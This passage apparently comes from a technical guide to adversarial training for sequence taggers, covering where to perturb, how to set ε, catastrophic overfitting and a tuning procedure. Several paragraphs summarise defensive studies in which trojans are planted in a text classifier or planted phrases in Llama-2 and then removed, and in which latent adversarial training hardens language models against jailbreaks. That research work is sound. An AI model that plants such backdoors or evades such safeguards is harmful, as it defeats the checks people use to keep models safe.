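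Another option is to rotate the hidden vectors instead of adding a perturbation to them. A network can make an added perturbation relatively smaller by increasing its activations, but larger activations don't reduce the effect of a rotation. Maxout networks, which have unbounded activations, have been trained successfully with rotations, but the regularising effect was much weaker than that of an additive perturbation at the input.

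Goodfellow and colleagues reported that perturbing the last hidden layer caused underfitting, meaning that the network could no longer fit its training data well, and their best results from perturbing hidden layers never involved the last one. They had expected this because they think adversarial training is clearly useful only if the part of the network above the perturbation can learn to resist it. That part must give nearly constant output close to each training example and still give different outputs for different examples. Only a linear layer sits above the last hidden layer, and it can't do both.

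For example, suppose h has one coordinate, which is 1 for names and −1 for other words, and ε = 0.5. A linear layer computes w·h, so the shift halves the score of a name from w to 0.5w, whatever the value of w. If U has an additional nonlinear layer, it can learn to double h and clip the result to the range from −1 to 1. Both 1 and 0.5 then give 1, and both −1 and −0.5 give −1, so the shift has no effect.

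Goodfellow and colleagues gave no figures for their hidden-layer experiments, so the size of these differences is unknown. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues published figures for a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one network with FGSM at the input and another with it at the intermediate layers, both with equal weight on the clean and perturbed losses. They also trained two networks with the method described earlier, which saves computation by reusing the gradient signs from the previous batch. The table gives accuracy in per cent on unmodified test images and on images that FGSM had altered by ε in the maximum norm.

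| Training | Unmodified | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 67.5 | 49.6 | 34.7 |
| FGSM at the input | 88.7 | 86.4 | 84.1 | 77.1 |
| FGSM at hidden layers | 90.9 | 87.8 | 83.9 | 69.9 |
| Stored signs at hidden layers | 91.2 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 68.4 |
| Stored signs, with clean loss | 91.5 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 64.8 |

Perturbing the hidden layers raised accuracy on unmodified images by 1.5 points, while perturbing the input lowered it by 0.7. Input training did 7.2 points better under the strongest attack, but that test favours it because the attack used the same method on the same layer as its training. Even so, hidden-layer FGSM did slightly better against the weakest attack and about equally well at ε = 0.04. Judging from this table, perturbing the hidden layers is the better choice when the main goal is better results on ordinary data, but not when an attack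 on the input is expected.

With stored signs, accuracy on unmodified images rose by about 0.6 to 3.2 points across three architectures on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, it rose from 56.1% to 59.2%. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also gradually extended the perturbation from the first layer to deeper ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 89.5% with only the shallowest layers perturbed to 91.3% with the deepest included. They concluded that the deeper layers matter most, but each extension also increased the number of perturbed layers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of perturbing more layers.

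In one of their smaller experiments, they trained a network of two fully connected layers on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 images and perturbed the output of both layers. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 43.3%, while FGSM at the input reached 40.5%. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that perturbing the last hidden layer causes underfitting. The network's hyperbolic tangent units have bounded outputs, which may explain the difference. The experiment also used stored signs and perturbed two layers at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing the last one.

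Sankaranarayanan and colleagues examined how this small network's encoding of an image responds to small changes in different directions. Input training had strongly reduced the response in all directions. Hidden-layer training had strongly reduced it only in the directions where it was already weak, and left it mostly intact in the leading directions, where it was strongest. They suggest that this explains the trade-off in the table, since the leading directions carry the differences the network needs to classify ordinary images.

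They also found that hidden-layer perturbations transfer between images. In a network without adversarial training, adding the previous image's gradient signs at all hidden layers cut accuracy from 92.4% to 21.7% at ε = 0.1. Adding them only at the input made almost no difference. Harmful directions are therefore largely specific to one image at the input but shared by many images deeper in the network. The output layer of a two-label tagger is the extreme case of this sharing. Perturbing a higher layer of a tagger thus probably makes the perturbation less specific to each sentence.

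The newer image experiment by Casper and colleagues also supports perturbing a late layer. They fine-tuned a 50-layer network on ImageNet for one epoch, with PGD perturbations either at the input or at the output of the last convolutional block, and tested it with 18 kinds of attack not used in training. They saved many versions of each network and plotted accuracy under attack against accuracy on clean images. The area under the curve through the best versions improved by 68% more with hidden-layer training than with input training. Only an averaging step and a linear classifier lie above the perturbed layer, so this is the position that Goodfellow and colleagues warned against, yet it gave better results than the input. However, one epoch of fine-tuning gives a network far less time to inflate its activations than training from scratch.

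### An early layer for text classification

Casper and colleagues found the opposite for text. They used DeBERTa-v3-large, a pretrained transformer with 24 layers, to classify whether a passage describes someone being injured. They first planted eight trojans (deliberately taught errors) by adding 250 copies each of eight mislabelled passages to the training data. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data with PGD perturbations at the embeddings, PGD perturbations after layer 3, or random perturbations of the hidden vectors. None of these methods altered the text used for fine-tuning.

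The test data consisted of ordinary passages, the eight planted ones, and passages people wrote to fool such a classifier. Casper and colleagues measured performance by AUC and again compared the curves through the best versions. Training at layer 3 improved the area under the curve by 1.1% more than embedding-level training on the passages written to fool such a classifier, and by 1.0% more on the trojans. The advantage appeared among versions that balanced clean and robust performance. At other points on the curve, embedding-level or random perturbations sometimes did better.

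This difference of about 1% is small, and the way they chose the layer probably exaggerates it. They tried perturbing many layers and kept one that performed well on clean and adversarial data, but there was only one set of embeddings to perturb. Part of the advantage could therefore come from the selection. They varied ε for all methods but do not list the values.

The layer search is more informative for taggers. Casper and colleagues made layers comparable by setting each layer's perturbation bound to a fixed proportion of the size of its activations. Averaged over three training runs, most early layers did relatively well and layer 3 did best. In a separate experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, a text generator with 32 layers, they chose layer 4. Both layers are one eighth of the way up their models. They also tried perturbing the queries, keys and values from which a transformer computes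 attention, but consistently got better results from perturbing the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. In a transformer tagger, h is the residual stream after a given layer.

Casper and colleagues trained the generator on two data sets to stop producing undesirable text and planted phrases. Hidden-layer training removed the planted phrases better than embedding-level training on one data set and worse on the other, although the phrases were identical. Each of the three kinds of perturbation made the phrases more persistent in some configurations. Casper and colleagues conclude that hidden-layer training generally does better than embedding-level training, but is less predictable and takes more effort to set up, partly because it is sensitive to the choice of layer.

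It is unclear why an early layer should suit transformers and a late one convolutional networks. Perturbing layer 3 may work well because the shift still passes through 21 layers, so training can adjust much of the model to it, while the vectors there already contain some context. If so, perturbing embeddings should also work well in text classification, and embedding-level training was only slightly behind.

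### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Since then, researchers have used latent adversarial training mostly to make language models refuse harmful requests more reliably. Many use a targeted version, which moves the representation towards a particular bad response instead of in whatever direction raises the loss. The model is then trained to give the right response anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes this as directing the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours. In a tagger, the equivalent would be pushing the vector for "Mars" towards a chosen wrong label, such as B-PER.

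Recent experiments often perturb several depths together instead of looking for the best one. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) perturb the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Qwen3-8B at once. They use 16 PGD steps within a Euclidean radius of 6, followed by four weight updates on the same batch. For comparison, an FGSM step of Euclidean length 6 in a vector of 4,096 numbers would move each number by about 0.094.

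Their training data are only 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", which the model must disagree with even when the perturbation pushes it towards agreement. The original weights stay frozen, and only small adapters are updated. After 30 of these training rounds, the model complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test. Its scores on general knowledge and arithmetic had barely changed, though they began to fall with further training. The model also refused 66% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 53% before training. A model that had undergone latent adversarial training on explicitly harmful prompts refused 99%. Since the two trained models differed in their training data, the gap between them is weak evidence about the choice of layers.

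*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares latent adversarial training with its own method, which adjusts a model's activations while it is running. The comparison covered four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. On three, latent adversarial training reached higher peak safety. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were about equally safe, but the adversarially trained model lost markedly more general usefulness, measured by knowledge, instruction following and fluency. For a tagger, the equivalent risk is a lower F1 on ordinary text.

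*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces layer-wise adversarial patch training, which perturbs hidden layers with random noise instead of a gradient step. The method draws random numbers, rescales them to the same mean and spread as the coordinates of the hidden vector, and adds them to it. The shift is therefore about as long as the vector, far larger than a typical FGSM step. For each training example, the method perturbs a layer where such a shift had previously made a model give an unsafe answer. It then trains the model to give its original, safe answer despite the shift.

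Training lasted only 20 steps. Gu and colleagues then averaged the new weights with the original ones, choosing the proportions to keep accuracy on a set of common-sense questions within 0.05 of its former value. In all six models they tested, random shifts then led to unsafe answers less often. Averaged over the most sensitive layer and its neighbours, the rate of unsafe answers fell by 0.07 in the worst case and by 0.35 in the best, from 0.57 to 0.22. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell in five of the models, by at most 0.05, and rose in the sixth. The main test used the same kind of shift as the training, so it is stronger evidence that the models learned to resist that shift than that they became robust in general.

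The most sensitive layer also moved in every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, it moved from layer 27 to layer 14 in the base version and from 14 to 19 in the instruction-tuned one. If taggers behave similarly, strengthening the single weakest layer might only expose another, which would be a reason to perturb several layers or to change the layer during training. But Gu and colleagues did not compare their choice of layers with random layers or with the embeddings in these tests, so they can't show that the targeting made the difference.

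### Which findings apply to taggers

None of these experiments trained a sequence tagger. Their models either assigned one label to a whole image or passage, or generated text, and most of the language experiments used many gradient steps or a random shift instead of FGSM. Some of the conclusions still apply to taggers because they follow from the mathematics of the output layer.

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about the last hidden layer is one of these, and it also holds with a CRF. The transition scores don't depend on h and the label scores are linear in it, so the difference between the score of the correct sequence y and that of a wrong sequence y′ is linear in h as well. Within a limit of ε per coordinate, the most damaging shift for that pair reduces the difference by

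ε × Σ ‖W(yᵢ) − W(yᵢ′)‖₁

where W(k) is the weight vector of label k, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and the outer sum runs over all words. This amount is the same for every h. A CRF thus has no more ability than a softmax layer to flatten its response around the training examples.

It is less certain that this causes serious underfitting in a tagger. That depends on ε and on how far the encoder can separate the labels. The outputs of an LSTM are bounded, like the activations in the small network for which Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reported a gain. A tagger with a single LSTM layer has no middle layer to perturb instead, but one could add a small nonlinear layer between the LSTM and the label scores and perturb that layer's input. This would give U the capacity that a linear layer lacks, though any gain in F1 is conjecture.

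*Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* (Yang, Wu and Zhao, 2023) gives some direct evidence that the output end of a tagger needs attention. In a BERT-based name tagger, the label decoder could change its prediction for an inserted word after a change elsewhere in the sentence, even though the word's hidden vectors before and after that change had an average cosine similarity above 0.93. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.93 are still separated by about 37% of that length, so the shift is not negligible. This finding suggests that training a decoder on shifted vectors might be useful, but a linear decoder, where the sensitivity shows up, is also the part of the tagger least able to learn resistance by itself.

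For taggers, the preference for early layers in transformers is a guess, based on a narrow margin in one passage classifier trained with PGD. A passage classifier can combine evidence from many words into one decision, whereas a tagger needs accurate information at every position, including exactly where each name starts and stops. The best depth for a tagger could easily be different. If it is the same, hidden-layer training loses most of its speed advantage, because perturbing after layer 3 of 24 leaves seven eighths of the encoder in U. An FGSM training step would then take about 1.9 times as much computation as an ordinary one, compared with 2 times when perturbing the embeddings.

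The idea that hidden-layer FGSM would improve a tagger's F1 on ordinary text more than embedding-level FGSM is also conjecture. The image results of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest it would, but their input was pixels, and a word embedding is already a learned representation with some of the properties of a hidden layer. A convincing test would train the same tagger with FGSM at the embeddings, at several middle layers and at the encoder output. It would scale ε to the size of the activations at each layer and tune the embedding version as carefully as the others. A run with random shifts of the same size would show whether the gradient contributes anything.

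## Setting the size of the perturbation

For a given layer, ε determines how much harder the perturbed pass is than the clean one. Published values for language models range from 0.01 to 6, but they are hard to interpret without knowing which norm was used, how many coordinates it covers and the typical size of the vectors at that layer.

### The same ε in different norms

The same ε usually produces a much larger perturbation in FGSM than in FGM. FGSM changes every number in the representation by ε, while FGM usually limits the Euclidean length of the whole sentence's perturbation to ε. BERT, a widely used pretrained transformer, represents each token (a word or a piece of one) with 768 numbers. An FGSM step with ε = 0.01 therefore moves each token's vector a Euclidean distance of 0.01 × √768, or about 0.277. A sentence of twenty tokens has 15,360 numbers and moves about 1.24 in total. Under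 FGM's usual limit, the same sentence moves 0.01, about 124 times less.

The two methods also divide the perturbation differently among the words. Suppose the gradients for the four words of "Mark Watney visited Mars" have the lengths shown below, because the tagger's predictions are uncertain for the person and nearly certain for the rest. The FGM perturbation has a total length of 1, and FGSM uses an ε of about 0.018, which gives the same total length when each word has 768 dimensions.

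| Word | Length of gradient | Shift with FGM | Shift with FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 0.6 | 0.597 | 0.5 |
| Watney | 0.8 | 0.796 | 0.5 |
| visited | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| Mars | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.5 |

FGSM moves "visited" 25 times as far as FGM does, although its label, O, is easy to predict. In name recognition most words are labelled O, so most of an FGSM perturbation falls on words outside any name. Some of that is useful, because a tagger can also mistake ordinary words for names. If the layers above the perturbation mix information between words, the shifts on easy words can combine to disturb the labelling of a difficult one. A twenty-word sentence may therefore be much harder to label after an FGSM step than a three-word one with the same ε.

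FGM with a fixed total length has the opposite problem, because each word moves less as the sentence gets longer. Yasunaga and colleagues corrected for this by setting ε = c√D, where D is the total number of coordinates in the sentence's word and character embeddings. They first rescaled every coordinate to a variance of one, so a sentence's embeddings have a typical length of √D and c is the size of the perturbation relative to that length. In their English tagger, "Mark Watney visited Mars" has four word vectors of 100 numbers and 21 character vectors of 30, so D = 1,030. With c = 0.01, FGM moves the sentence by 0.32. An FGSM step of 0.01 per coordinate would have the same length, so their c can serve as a rough guide to ε for FGSM on embeddings of that scale.

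BERT also adds marker tokens at the start and end of a text, and FGSM moves their vectors by the full ε. Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with BERT*, left the opening marker unperturbed when classifying sentiment towards a particular product feature, because perturbing every vector had not improved the results. A tagger doesn't need to label the markers, but its encoder may use them as context, so anyone reporting ε should also report whether the markers were perturbed.

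### How a network can escape a fixed ε

A network can weaken the effect of a fixed ε by enlarging its hidden vectors. In the three-number example, h = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), w = (1, −2, 0.5) and the clean score is 0.95. Multiplying h by 10 and dividing w by 10 leaves the clean score unchanged, so the tagger behaves the same on ordinary text. However, FGSM with ε = 0.1 now lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035 instead of 0.35, and the loss rises from 0.327 to 0.337 instead of 0.437. Training on the perturbed loss therefore encourages this rescaling, even though it teaches the tagger nothing about language.

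A frozen encoder can't escape in this way, and an LSTM can do so only to a limited extent because its outputs are bounded.

A model can make a perturbation of fixed size negligible by learning large embeddings. Miyato and colleagues called this a "pathological solution" and normalised the embeddings to prevent it. Yasunaga and colleagues repeated the normalisation each time the embeddings entered the LSTM, and also normalised the embeddings of their ordinary tagger to keep the comparison fair. When the variance is weighted by word frequency, as in Miyato and colleagues' version, a rare word can still have a large embedding. A word that makes up one in 100,000 tokens could have a value of 100 in some coordinate and add only about 0.1 to that coordinate's variance. The perturbation would then be negligible for this word, even though rare words most need the training. Normalising the embeddings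 also doesn't control the size of hidden vectors in higher layers.

At a hidden layer, the designer can perturb h just after layer normalisation, which rescales each word's vector to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Most versions then multiply every coordinate by a learned gain. If the designer adds the perturbation δ after that multiplication, the network can again weaken its effect by raising the gains and lowering the weights above them. Adding δ between the rescaling and the gain prevents this, because the gain then enlarges the perturbation along with the vector. Adding δ before the rescaling is a poor choice, because the network can enlarge the vector so that the normalisation shrinks the perturbation.

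The third remedy is to let ε grow with the activations:

ε = r × (average absolute value of the coordinates of h)

In the example, the average is 0.267, so ε = 0.1 corresponds to r = 0.375. After h has grown tenfold, the same r gives ε = 1, and the score again falls by 0.35. A relative ε also makes layers easier to compare.

Setting ε to r times the average absolute activation has two weaknesses. First, transformers often have a few coordinates far larger than the rest, and these raise the average. If 767 coordinates are 0.1 and one is 100, the average is 0.23, and r = 0.25 moves the ordinary coordinates by more than half their own value. Setting a separate ε for each coordinate from its standard deviation avoids this. Second, the activations may drift upwards during training. If the program treats ε as a constant when it updates the weights, each update still tends to enlarge the vectors,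 and ε then grows to match, so the growth has no lasting benefit. Recording the average size of the activations during training would reveal this drift.

### Too small and too large

With ε = 0.001, the score in the example falls by 0.0035 and the loss rises by about 0.001. The gradient from the perturbed pass is only about 0.25% larger than the clean gradient, so training is nearly the same as training twice on the clean sentence, but it still requires the extra pass. Rounding can also remove the perturbation. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1.

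FGSM and FGM rely on the slope of the loss at the starting point, and Meng, Devasier and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims*, point out that too large a step can lower the loss. Suppose that the loss along the step is 0.3 + t − 2t², where t is the distance moved. The slope at the start is 1, so a linear estimate puts the loss at 0.9 after a step of 0.6. But the loss peaks at t = 0.25 and falls to 0.18 by t = 0.6, which makes the perturbed sentence easier for the tagger than the clean one, whose loss is 0.3.

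A large step can also reach a point where the old label is no longer right. In the three-number example, the prediction flips once ε exceeds 0.95 / 3.5, or about 0.271. A flip alone does no harm, since training is supposed to correct mistakes, but it is a problem if words with different labels can reach the same vector. Suppose the tagger also sees a word that is not part of a name, with the vector (0.1, 0.2, −0.3). Each coordinate is within 0.4 of the name's, so with ε = 0.2 both words can reach (0.3, 0, −0.1). If ε is 0.2 or more, no upper part, however large, can label both words correctly throughout their permitted regions. The lower part has to move the vectors further apart, which it can't do if the text doesn't give it the information to tell the words apart.

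These limits vary from word to word, so any single ε for the whole corpus is a compromise. A perturbation small enough to preserve the distinction between a name and a verb may be too large to preserve the one between "Mars" the planet and "Mars" the company.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also fail at a perturbation size that seemed to work for many epochs. In catastrophic overfitting, a network loses its resistance to PGD within one epoch but still does well against the one-step attack it trains on. Besides a random start, Wong and colleagues proposed running PGD on a small batch of training images during training and stopping when accuracy on that batch collapses. Without a random start, stopping in time left 38.9% accuracy under PGD instead of zero. Accuracy on unmodified images was only 71.1%, compared with 85.2% after full training, because the network had not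 finished learning.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the failure on the same small colour images, using FGSM at the input with ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the loss after PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss after FGSM, so a single step had been almost as damaging as many steps.

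They traced the change to the shape of the loss. FGSM finds the worst shift if the gradient is constant throughout the permitted region. To test whether it was, they measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means the first is no help in predicting the second. The cosine dropped sharply when the overfitting began. The loss had become strongly curved around each training image, so the one-step shift was harmless while other shifts of the same size still made the network misclassify the image.

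This led Andriushchenko and Flammarion to argue that the random start helps by shortening the perturbation. With the step of 1.25ε that Wong and colleagues recommend, the perturbation's expected length is about 0.89 times that of plain FGSM. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 achieved 45.4% accuracy under attack, close to the 45.6% achieved with the random start. Wong and colleagues had suggested that the random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with PGD but moved every final perturbation to a corner of the permitted region, where each coordinate is ε or −ε, as in FGSM. The network reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, against 50.5% with ordinary PGD, so variety inside the region did not improve accuracy.

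In the same experiments, a random start raised the largest workable ε only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero again. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that longer training also brings the failure back, with a random start delaying it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) emphasizes recovery. Plain FGSM stayed effective in its experiments if the program switched to PGD for a few batches whenever overfitting appeared, whereas training with a random start but without this switch failed after about 15,000 batches.

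Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalizes disagreement between the gradients at an image and at a nearby random point. This keeps the loss close enough to linear for a single step to work, but it requires additional backpropagation. Other researchers have since tried starting points that are learned or saved from earlier epochs. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews these methods and concludes that they still do not adequately explain the mechanism.

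All these experiments perturbed pixels. In a tagger, the risk depends on which layer is perturbed. If the perturbation is applied directly below a linear output layer with two labels and a softmax, FGSM finds the exact worst shift, so this failure can't occur. It can occur when there are several nonlinear layers above the perturbation. Including the clean loss in the training objective may help, as may training for only the few epochs that a pretrained tagger usually needs, but neither is guaranteed to prevent the failure.

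The collapse matters even if the only goal is a better F1 on ordinary text, because afterwards the FGSM shift barely raises the loss and the second pass no longer trains the tagger on anything difficult. A sudden fall in the perturbed loss to near or below the clean loss is therefore a warning sign rather than a sign of success.

### A similar collapse in toxicity classifiers

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) trained BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic passages. They used FGM with ε = 1.0 for ten epochs, on human-written comments (Jigsaw) and machine-generated statements (ToxiGen). In describing this training, they do not name the layer they perturbed. The attack in their test replaced words, using gradients to help choose the replacements.

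| Epoch | BERT on Jigsaw, clean | BERT on Jigsaw, attacked | RoBERTa on Jigsaw, clean | RoBERTa on Jigsaw, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.98 | 30.82 | 94.89 | 69.01 |
| 2 | 95.10 | 35.98 | 93.46 | 12.40 |
| 3 | 94.96 | 42.74 | 94.29 | 24.79 |
| 4 | 94.63 | 10.93 | 93–94 | 23–32 |
| 5 | 94.01 | 5.96 | 93–94 | 23–32 |

BERT's accuracy on attacked text fell by three quarters between the third and fourth epochs, while its accuracy on clean text changed by a third of a point and the training loss kept falling. Clean accuracy was an especially poor guide because only 7.9% of the test comments were toxic, so a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would have scored about 92%.

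On ToxiGen, the same ε caused no collapse. BERT stayed between about 31% and 35% on attacked text, and RoBERTa climbed from 22.9% to 38.7% by the ninth epoch. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to a single attention head (one of the units through which a transformer combines information from different words) that dominates the Jigsaw classifiers. In their view, FGM follows the gradients through that head and makes the model depend on it even more. They show that the head is important, but they do not retrain without it to see whether the collapse disappears. This also may not be the same failure as in the image models, since the test used word replacements and did not compare one gradient step with several. Whatever the cause, the result matters for choosing ε because the same value was stable on one data set and caused a collapse on another, with the same model and method.

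### Sizes that researchers have tried

Karimi and colleagues published the most useful comparison of perturbation sizes for a tagger. Their task was aspect extraction, which means labelling the features of a product that a review comments on, such as "battery" or "waiter". They applied FGM to BERT's input embeddings, with ε as the perturbation's Euclidean length, and gave the clean and perturbed losses equal weight. They started from either ordinary BERT or a version further pretrained on reviews. The table gives F1 without adversarial training and the change in points at each ε.

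| Model and reviews | F1 without | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, laptops | 81.19 | +0.74 | +0.14 | +0.36 | +0.39 | −0.85 |
| BERT, restaurants | 75.54 | +0.62 | +0.33 | +0.83 | +0.84 | +0.72 |
| Further-trained BERT, laptops | 84.80 | +0.45 | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.11 | −1.04 |
| Further-trained BERT, restaurants | 79.22 | +0.93 | +0.20 | +0.58 | +0.67 | +0.98 |

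The clearest pattern is that both models did worse on laptop reviews at ε = 5. Karimi and colleagues suggest that the perturbed laptop sentences differ too much from the originals for the same labels to apply. On restaurant reviews, however, ε = 5 raised F1 and was the best value for one of the models. When the same researchers classified the sentiment towards an aspect, the further-trained model again did best on restaurants at ε = 5, gaining 1.06 points of accuracy, but lost 0.73 points on laptops. Karimi (2022) concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Text Analysis with Deep Learning and Data Augmentation*, that small values help more consistently, though usually by less, and that large ones are riskier.

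The perturbation probably doesn't explain the gains at ε = 0.01. Spread over twenty tokens, a perturbation of that length moves each coordinate by about 0.00008 on average, yet the gains are larger than at ε = 0.1 in all four rows. They could be due to chance, since the test sets contain only 654 and 622 aspects. They could also come from the second pass. If it draws a new dropout mask, the model trains on two different versions of each sentence per update, which could help even without an adversarial shift. Running both passes with δ = 0 would show whether the gains depend on the perturbation, and any search over ε should include that run. The rule for choosing which saved version of a model to keep can matter as much as adversarial training. In the thesis, an ordinary model chosen by a different rule did about as well as the adversarially trained one.

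Yasunaga and colleagues tried values of c from 0.001 to 0.1 for part-of-speech tagging and, for each treebank (a corpus with grammatical labels), chose the one that scored best on development data. They used 0.01 for English newspaper text and for Spanish, and 0.05 for the other 26 treebanks. They note that at c = 1 the perturbation would be about as large as the embedding and could change the sentence's meaning.

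Other papers use a single fixed value. Hoque, Rahman and Hossain (2025), in *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1*, used true FGSM on token embeddings to classify hate speech in Bangla, with ε = 0.1, equal loss weights and perturbation in every other epoch. For one group of models trained on different splits of the data, the perturbation raised F1 on types of hate speech from 72.05 to 72.17. After preliminary tuning, Sajad U P (2025), in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, chose FGM with ε = 0.01 on the embeddings of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. He recommends retuning for new data. His perturbed loss has half the weight of the clean loss, which further weakens the adversarial training.

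For comparison, the next table converts each ε into the root-mean-square shift per coordinate for a text of twenty tokens with 768 numbers each. Yasunaga and colleagues' value needs no conversion.

| Study | Task | Step on embeddings | ε | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi and colleagues | Aspect extraction | FGM | 0.01 to 5 | 0.00008 to 0.04 |
| Yasunaga and colleagues | Parts of speech | FGM | 0.01√D or 0.05√D | 0.01 or 0.05 |
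| Hoque and colleagues | Hate speech | FGSM | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sajad U P | Phishing | FGM | 0.01 | 0.00008 |

The two fixed values differ by a factor of ten, but the perturbations they produce differ in size by a factor of more than a thousand. Hoque and colleagues' setting moves such a text two and a half times as far as the largest step in Karimi and colleagues' search. Even the converted figures aren't fully comparable, because only Yasunaga and colleagues normalised their embeddings to a known scale. None of these values carries over to a hidden layer, because the vectors there have yet another scale.

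### A tuning procedure

Clean development data alone can't show whether ε is right. Sajad U P's results make this plain. With and without FGM, his classifier was 98.0% accurate on clean emails. After random changes to 20% of the characters, accuracy was 60.5% with FGM and 54.5% without. Training on misspelled text helped far more, reaching 91.6%, so a search over ε should also include this simpler alternative. For a tagger, a reasonable procedure is as follows:

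1. Train an ordinary tagger, giving its learning rate, dropout and number of epochs as much attention as the adversarial version will get. Measure the average absolute value of h at the chosen layer, leaving out padding, and express ε as a fraction r of it.

2. Prepare two development sets. One comes from the same source as the training text. The other is shifted, for example by typing errors in 5%, 10% and 20% of characters, or by a change of subject matter. The errors must not add or remove spaces, or the words and labels will no longer match. Use the same altered copy for every model, and keep the kind of noise or the domain of the final test out of it.

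3. Apply FGSM to the ordinary tagger at widely spaced values, such as r = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. For each, compare the actual rise in the loss with the predicted rise, ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Drop values at which the loss rises far less than predicted or most labels change. Also drop any at which nothing measurable happens.

4. Train with the remaining values, using at least three random seeds for each. Add one run with both passes but δ = 0, and one with random signs in place of the gradient's signs.

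5. After every epoch, record F1 on both development sets. On a small fixed sample, also compare the loss after one FGSM step with the loss after several PGD steps within the same ε. If the two separate suddenly, go back to the last good version and try a smaller step before trying anything more elaborate.

6. Decide in advance how much clean F1 you are willing to lose, taking into account how much it varies between seeds. Among the values within that limit, choose the one with the highest F1 on the shifted set. If two are too close to separate, take the smaller.

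Suppose the δ = 0 run scores 90.0 on clean text and 78.0 on shifted text, and the clean score may fall by at most 0.3 points. At r = 0.03 the clean and shifted scores are 90.2 and 79.5, at r = 0.1 they are 89.9 and 81.0, and at r = 0.3 they are 88.7 and 81.4. The procedure selects r = 0.1 because it has the highest shifted score within the limit. The shifted score is higher still at r = 0.3, but that run loses 1.3 points on clean text. Using only the clean scores would have selected r = 0.03.

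## Why the training could help on unseen text

A development set can show that a certain ε raises F1, but not why. One possible explanation is that the perturbation penalizes sensitivity, which discourages the tagger from reacting strongly to small differences in h that may be accidents of the training text. Another is that each shifted vector stands in for a sentence that is not in the training data. Both are plausible, but random shifts could work in the same two ways, so it also matters whether using the gradient improves on random shifts.

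### A penalty on sensitivity

By the linear approximation described earlier, an FGSM step on h raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient coordinates, written ‖g‖₁:

L_adv ≈ L_clean + ε‖g‖₁

For FGM, the Euclidean length ‖g‖₂ takes the place of ‖g‖₁. Substituting the FGSM estimate into the mixed loss gives

L_mix ≈ α · L_clean + (1 − α)(L_clean + ε‖g‖₁) = L_clean + (1 − α)ε‖g‖₁

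The mixed objective is therefore roughly the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on its sensitivity to h. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.05‖g‖₁.

In the three-number example, ‖g‖₁ is 0.976. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives a perturbed loss of 0.425, compared with the actual 0.437. It underestimates the rise in loss by about 11% at this ε, but by only about 1% at ε = 0.01.

Adding the penalty to the loss directly would require differentiating a gradient, which is called double backpropagation and is slower. FGSM training gets nearly the same effect with two ordinary backward passes. It holds δ constant, so the weight gradient at h + δ is approximately the weight gradient at h plus the weight gradient of the penalty.

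The penalty discourages the tagger from using weak evidence. With a linear U, a coordinate contributes wᵢhᵢ to the clean score, and FGSM subtracts ε|wᵢ|. If hᵢ is smaller than ε, the coordinate can't help the perturbed score, so training keeps its weight only if the weight lowers the clean loss by more than it raises the perturbed loss. This helps when the coordinate matches the labels by coincidence in the training text, but it does harm when the coordinate carries a faint, real clue, such as an unusual spelling that marks foreign surnames, because the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two.

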